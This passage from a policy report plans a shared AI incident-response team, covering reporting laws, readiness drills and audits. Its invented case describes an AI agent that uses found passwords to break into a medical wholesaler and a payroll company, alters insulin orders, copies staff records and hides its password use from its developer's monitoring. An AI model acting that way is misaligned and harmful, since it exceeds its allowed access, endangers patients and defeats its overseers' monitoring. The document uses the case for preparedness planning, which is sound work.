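| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | One phone call from the team may create a reasonable belief |
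| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The clock may start when the team identifies the developer's model |
| Australia's planned law | Announced on 10 November 2026 | "Rapid" reporting | Depends on the final text |

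The final RAISE Act dates from March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from January. The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Australia's plan, described in Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, also includes independent tests of models.

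The American deadlines are less demanding than they look, because few events qualify. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage.
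- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

California's definition is nearly the same. An agent that was about to disrupt a hospital's drug supply, but had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer, might not trigger even the 24-hour deadline, which applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident.

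*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The November recommendations would widen reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, also argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

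New York's "reasonable belief" rule could discourage developers from calling the team, since they may prefer not to learn something that triggers a 72-hour reporting deadline. The membership contract can counter this by requiring them to call on suspicion alone. Reporting early is also less risky than developers may think, because New York lets them amend the report later and exempts it from public records requests.

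The team shouldn't file reports for its members, but it can give them all the same timeline of the incident so that their reports don't contradict each other. Victims can report an incident themselves without waiting for the developer, because California's reporting portal is open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

### An invented case

In February 2027 a customer asks firm A's agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent finds passwords in a shared file and uses them to log in to the systems of two companies, a medical wholesaler in Ohio and a payroll company in Germany. One of the organisation's two response teams is already busy abroad, so eight people are available to respond.

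| Hours after the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The wholesaler's night staff see an unknown account changing orders. They copy the logs, then disable the account. |
| 0:40 | They call the team. The director rates the incident level 2, and two responders join by phone. |
| 2:00 | The payroll company calls about an intruder who has copied staff records. Its logs show the same sequence of commands. |
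| 2:15 | The director sends every developer a description and asks for a reply within two hours. |
| 4:00 | Firm A finds a match, pauses the agent and cancels its passwords. |
| 4:30 | The payroll company sees more activity. Firm A finds a second copy of the agent and stops it by hour 5. |
| 5:30 | The payroll company asks for people on site. |
| 5:40 | The wholesaler discovers that the agent changed insulin orders for eleven hospitals. It asks for people too. |
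| 6:00 | The director raises the rating to level 1 and sends six responders to the wholesaler. |
| 10:00 | The team tests other developers' models. Firm B's model misuses passwords in 6 of 50 trials. |
| 12:00 | Firm B stops its agents from using any password that the customer has not supplied. |
| 18:00 | The responders reach the wholesaler and start restoring its orders from a backup. |
| 30:00 | Transcripts show that the agent hid its use of the passwords from firm A's monitoring. |
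| 44:00 | Firm A wants to restart the agent. |

If the wholesaler's staff had rebuilt their server first, the director would have had much less to send at 2:15, and firm A might have searched for days. At hour 4, firm A made a more ordinary mistake when it found the one account it was looking for and assumed it had finished. The payroll company's staff caught the error because the director had asked them to keep watching after firm A reported success.

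The wholesaler came first under the rule, although the payroll company had asked for people ten minutes earlier and had lost the bank details of two million workers. The wholesaler's insulin orders were still wrong, and patients could die if nobody corrected them. At the payroll company, the agent had stopped, and responders could not undo the copying. The wholesaler's staff began phoning the eleven hospitals without waiting for the responders. Two responders helped the payroll company remotely, and a contractor reached its office the next morning.

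The director told firm B about its flaw on a separate call so that the two developers, firms A and B, would not discuss when to bring their products back. For the same reason, the shared command included firm A and the two victims, while firm B worked with the director alone.

**The reports.** Several clocks run at once:

| Who reports, and under which rule | What starts the clock | Due by |
|---|---|---|
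| Firm A, under the organisation's 24-hour limit | It recognises its agent at hour 4 | Hour 28 |
| The payroll company, under EU data protection law (72 hours) | It learns of the copied records at hour 2 | Hour 74 |
| Firm A, under New York's and Illinois's laws (72 hours) | It sees the transcripts at hour 30 | Hour 102 |
| Firm A, under the EU code, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | It recognises its agent at hour 4 | Hour 124 |
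| Firm A, under SB 53 (15 days) | It sees the transcripts at hour 30 | Hour 390 |

The American state deadlines are the least certain. Nobody has been hurt, so they apply only if the agent's concealment shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and firm A's lawyers could spend a week arguing about that. It would be simpler to report by hour 28 and correct the details later. If a patient was injured after a hospital received the wrong insulin, a deadline could start running earlier. Firm B probably doesn't have to report, because its model misbehaved only in tests. Under Ortega's proposal it might have to anyway, since the flaw could weaken its national security case.

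**The restart.** By hour 44 firm A has a fix that has passed 50 trials in a row. This is limited evidence, because a fix that only reduced the failure rate to 2 per cent would still have a 36 per cent chance of passing all 50 (0.98^50). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, firm A needs about 3,000 clean trials, because 0.999^3000 is about 5 per cent. The trials should also vary, because the fix may work only on the examples that engineers used to build it.

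The director can't forbid a restart, but can record an objection and tell the victims. Firm A runs the extra trials and restarts on day 6, at first without letting the agent log in to outside systems. Firm B makes its own decision on day 4.

Eight people work on the response for 12 days. The first two days are free, and firm A pays $3,000 per person for each of the other ten, which comes to $240,000 plus travel. Firm A's incident commander signed the cost sheet every evening, so there is little to dispute. The victims pay nothing, and firm B pays for any further tests of its own model.

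In its review, the outside panel finds that firm A's monitoring had caught the same agent using a stranger's password nine days before the alert. A manager had closed the warning as a false alarm because the team was behind schedule. Firm A wants the published timeline to begin with the wholesaler's call, but the independent director refuses. The timeline published on day 30 includes the manager's decision but not the manager's name. The EU code requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and firm A can use the same record for it.

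## Testing whether the team is ready

In the invented case, eight responders were free, their tools worked and every developer answered the phone. Before a real emergency, members would want evidence that they could rely on all three. A year without call-outs provides none, because a capable team and an ineffective one look much the same when they aren't called out.

If six developers each have a 10 per cent chance of needing help in a year, as in the earlier example, there is a 53 per cent chance of a year without a call-out and a 15 per cent chance of three in a row. Members might then question spending $30 million a year. Exercises and spare staff are the easiest things to cut because nobody notices the loss at first, as with Alyeska's dedicated spill team.

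### How the Coast Guard rates spill responders

Since 1992 the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) has classified spill responders by the size of spill they appear able to handle in each port area. Classification is voluntary. An oil company that hires a classified responder can name it in its response plan instead of listing every pump and barrier.

The rating comes from a database in which responders record their equipment and staff. Software recalculates the rating every 24 hours. It estimates arrival times with a formula, so responders don't have to drive the route to earn the rating. For example, if a responder keeps its own equipment 70 miles from a port and has to call its crew in from home, the formula allows half an hour to raise the alarm, two hours to get ready and two hours to drive at 35 miles an hour, or four and a half hours in total.

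Inspectors usually visit once every three years and by appointment. They check that the listed equipment exists, run at least 10 per cent of the equipment systems, and read the training, maintenance and exercise records. A responder that loses 10 per cent or more of its capacity for at least 48 hours must report the loss within 72 hours. A responder may lose its rating if it sends too much equipment to a spill elsewhere.

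A rating is therefore decent evidence that a responder owns or has hired the right equipment, and that a sample of it worked on the day of the visit. It is much weaker evidence of how the crew would perform. The U.S. Coast Guard states that a rating "does not guarantee performance" and leaves each oil company responsible for checking that its responder is good enough. An inventory also cannot show that the whole industry has prepared for the wrong job, as it had before Deepwater Horizon.

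### Announced and surprise drills

Drills test some of what the inventory misses. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP) Guidelines* (2016), which three other federal agencies share, describe a three-year cycle in which a company has to practise every part of its plan. The main drills for ships and coastal facilities are:

| Drill | How often | Who judges it |
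|---|---|---|
| Reach the person in charge of the response | Every quarter, at least once a year outside business hours | The company |
| Managers work through a spill | Every year, with a worst case at least once in three years | The company |
| Deploy the responder's equipment | Every year | The company |
| Surprise drill that the company starts | Every year | The company |
| Surprise drill that the government starts | At most four a year in each Coast Guard port zone | The Coast Guard |

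A responder can hold one equipment drill for all its clients in an area, which avoids a lot of duplicated effort. It should rotate crews and equipment so that the best crew doesn't take every test.

Companies grade their own performance in four of the five drills. The government's surprise drills are more convincing, but they simulate a spill of no more than 50 barrels, and the Exxon Valdez spilled about 4,800 times as much. A facility that passes is exempt from further surprise drills for at least three years. Barriers should reach a spill near the shore within an hour and recovery equipment within two, but the U.S. Coast Guard treats these times as planning standards, and evaluators can pass a crew that arrives late.

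The surprise drills still seem worth having. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026), a January message to its units, describes them as a "cornerstone" of its exercise cycle. In June the Coast Guard gave an award to a petty officer in Virginia whose oversight of one drill had "exposed critical response shortcomings", according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 165/26* (2026). Under this year's revised classification rules, a responder that performs badly in a surprise drill may face an extra inspection, which can also be unannounced.

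### When experienced responders leave

American tanker spills have become so rare that people who have worked on one are retiring without experienced successors, according to the MarineLink column *Tanker Spills and Preserving OPA 90 Experience* (2023). The columnist, who worked in the system from its early years, watched a Deepwater Horizon press conference and recognised basic mistakes that people had learned to avoid after earlier spills. Those lessons were generally on record, but the people in charge apparently did not know them.

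This is one practitioner's opinion, without figures, but it is plausible. AI responders would probably leave sooner, for better-paid jobs. If a quarter of a 16-person team left each year, only about seven of the original members would remain after three years (16 × 0.75³). The column recommends collecting a short set of ground rules and teaching them through stories. An AI team could do this with little effort by having newcomers replay old incidents with someone who was there.

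### AI exercises since 2024

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, discussing what they would do. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes an exercise in which hackers got past an AI agent that was supposed to protect an organisation's email. The organisers kept some government officials out of the first two of three parts. These officials then joined a response already under way, and industry had to work with them. A shared AI team should include late arrivals in its own exercises, because its responders will usually arrive after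 the victim's staff have been working for hours.

Public accounts of the exercise describe its format in much more detail than its results. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists finding weaknesses in companies' and agencies' response plans as one aim. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) is a better model for publishing findings, although that exercise concerned cloud security and mainly affected food and agriculture. One finding was that organisations have trouble linking the technical response with business decisions and keep discovering points of failure as their plans mature, so a drill that finds no faults may have been too easy.

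Discussion exercises can expose confusion about who decides what, but not practical problems such as an expired password or logs that nobody can open. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that national AI institutes have tested agents together. Those tests examined models rather than the people who would respond to an incident. No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a full response drill.

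### What governments have prepared

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. About 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for responding to, recovering from and learning from AI incidents. About two-thirds had such arrangements for monitoring risks, so governments seem better prepared to notice an incident than to deal with one.

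The ten countries in the 40 per cent figure may not all have held an exercise. A country could earn even the top rating for response without one if it had an emergency plan and coordination between agencies, and had handled a real incident and reviewed it afterwards. The standard for cross-border work was stricter. It required a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and to have a sharing agreement or joint guidance with another country. Fewer than 30 per cent met this standard, or at most seven countries.

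High-income countries were better prepared overall. The upper-middle-income group, which includes China, Brazil and South Africa, had made progress on monitoring and response. Among the countries assessed, China has emergency guidelines for generative AI and the United States has held exercises. The assessment included only preparations its researchers could find in public, so it may have missed some, and it did not measure how well any exercise went.

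The World Internet Conference suggests learning from public health. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff across borders. An AI response team might have to help victims in Ohio and Germany on the same day, so it would need similar practice.

### A scorecard for an AI team

The tests and pass marks below are this report's own proposals. They follow the time limits in the response procedure and assume two teams of eight.

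| Test | How to run it | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | One call a month at a random hour | Duty manager answers within 10 minutes in 11 of 12 calls |
| Assembling | Two surprise call-outs a year, one at night or on a weekend | Six of eight responders at work within two hours |
| Access | One surprise test a year at each member | Responders find a marked record in the logs within four hours, at every member |
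| Log search | Two surprise warnings a year, with traces of a harmless agent in one member's logs | All members reply within two hours, and the affected one pauses the agent within another hour |
| Diagnosis | 20 staged incidents a year | 16 correct |
| Unfamiliar model | Twice a year, using a model the team has never examined | Team finds three of five planted faults within 24 hours |
| Two call-outs | Once a year, with the second call six hours after the first | Director rates both within an hour of each call, both callers get two responders by phone within an hour, and work on the first continues |

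The access test matters because outside investigators can arrive late, as METR's did after the Hugging Face break-in. The slowest member should determine the result, because an average would hide a member whose lawyers take three days to approve access. The seven results should also stay separate, because a team that answers the telephone in 30 seconds is not ready if it cannot read the logs.

In the diagnosis test, responders would receive logs from real or invented incidents. They would have to state how the intruder got in, whether it is still active and whose model is responsible, or say that the evidence isn't enough to identify the model. A few cases should involve human hackers and a few should be false alarms, so that the team can't score well by blaming an AI agent every time.

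Testing a team on only a few cases would prove very little. A team that is right 60 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five cases right. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, that team has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, while a team that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 96 per cent chance. Most cases can use recorded logs, so 20 a year should be affordable.

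The test on an unfamiliar model is probably the hardest to design. A new model's records may be in a different format, its transcripts may be much longer, and the team's usual analysis tools may fail on it. The auditor should therefore record both how many faults the responders find and how long they take to get the model running and read its output. If the team passes the ordinary diagnosis test but fails this one, it needs broader skills, and more practice on last year's models won't help much.

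A developer might mistake a surprise drill for a real attack and shut down a service that customers need. To reduce this risk, one person at each company should know about the drill and be able to stop it, and the test agent should run on a copy of the system. The auditor should also record who caused each failure, so that a developer that refuses access doesn't lower the team's score. That developer could pay the higher standing charge proposed earlier for a failed drill.

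### Keeping up with new models

The Coast Guard's three-year inspection cycle makes sense for skimmers, but it would be far too slow for AI. Developers may change how they store logs with each new model, without thinking of the response team. A reasonable schedule would be:

- **Access:** test every login once a month, and again whenever a developer changes its logging system.
- **Tools:** rerun a standard set of staged incidents within two weeks of each major model release. This should include the open-weight model that responders use for analysis, to make sure it still agrees to read malicious code.
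- **Staff:** have each responder requalify every six months, by working on a real incident or passing a drill.
- **Test cases:** replace a third of them every year, so that staff can't memorise the answers.

If five developers each released four major models a year, the team would have to rerun the tool tests about every two and a half weeks. Software would have to do most of this, with staff looking only at the failures.

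The Coast Guard's rule on lost capacity needs little change to work for AI incident response. Under it, the director would have 72 hours to tell members if two of the 16 responders (12.5 per cent) left or were away for more than 48 hours. When a whole team is on a call-out, members should hear the same day that only one team is left.

### Who should audit the team

Organisations are not reliable judges of their own training, even when they inspect others. GAO examined the Coast Guard's records of when it last reviewed its training courses and found that 63 per cent of the dates for fiscal year 2023 were blank. Some of those reviews may have taken place, but nobody could tell from the records.

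The members shouldn't do the audit either, because they are also being tested and some would like to pay less. A government AI institute has the technical knowledge, but it might need the team's help after an incident of its own. METR knows the developers well, but its staff would probably be on the team's list of outside experts. In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance, so an auditor would have few established methods to follow. That ranking deserves some caution because Irregular, one of the agenda's lead organisations, sells such audits.

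The independent directors could hire an auditor for a single three-year term. The auditor would need some staff who have run a CERT and others who understand AI models, and they could visit the team as INPO's reviewers visit nuclear plants. The auditor would choose the dates of surprise drills without telling the team's director. Members' chief executives and any government observers would see the full results. The public would see which tests the team passed, without details that could help an attacker.

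The test results could also protect the budget after quiet years. Before members vote on a cut, the director would have to state which pass marks the team could no longer meet, and the auditor would check the claim. Members could still save $3 million by giving up the ability to handle two call-outs, but hospitals and other potential victims would know about it.
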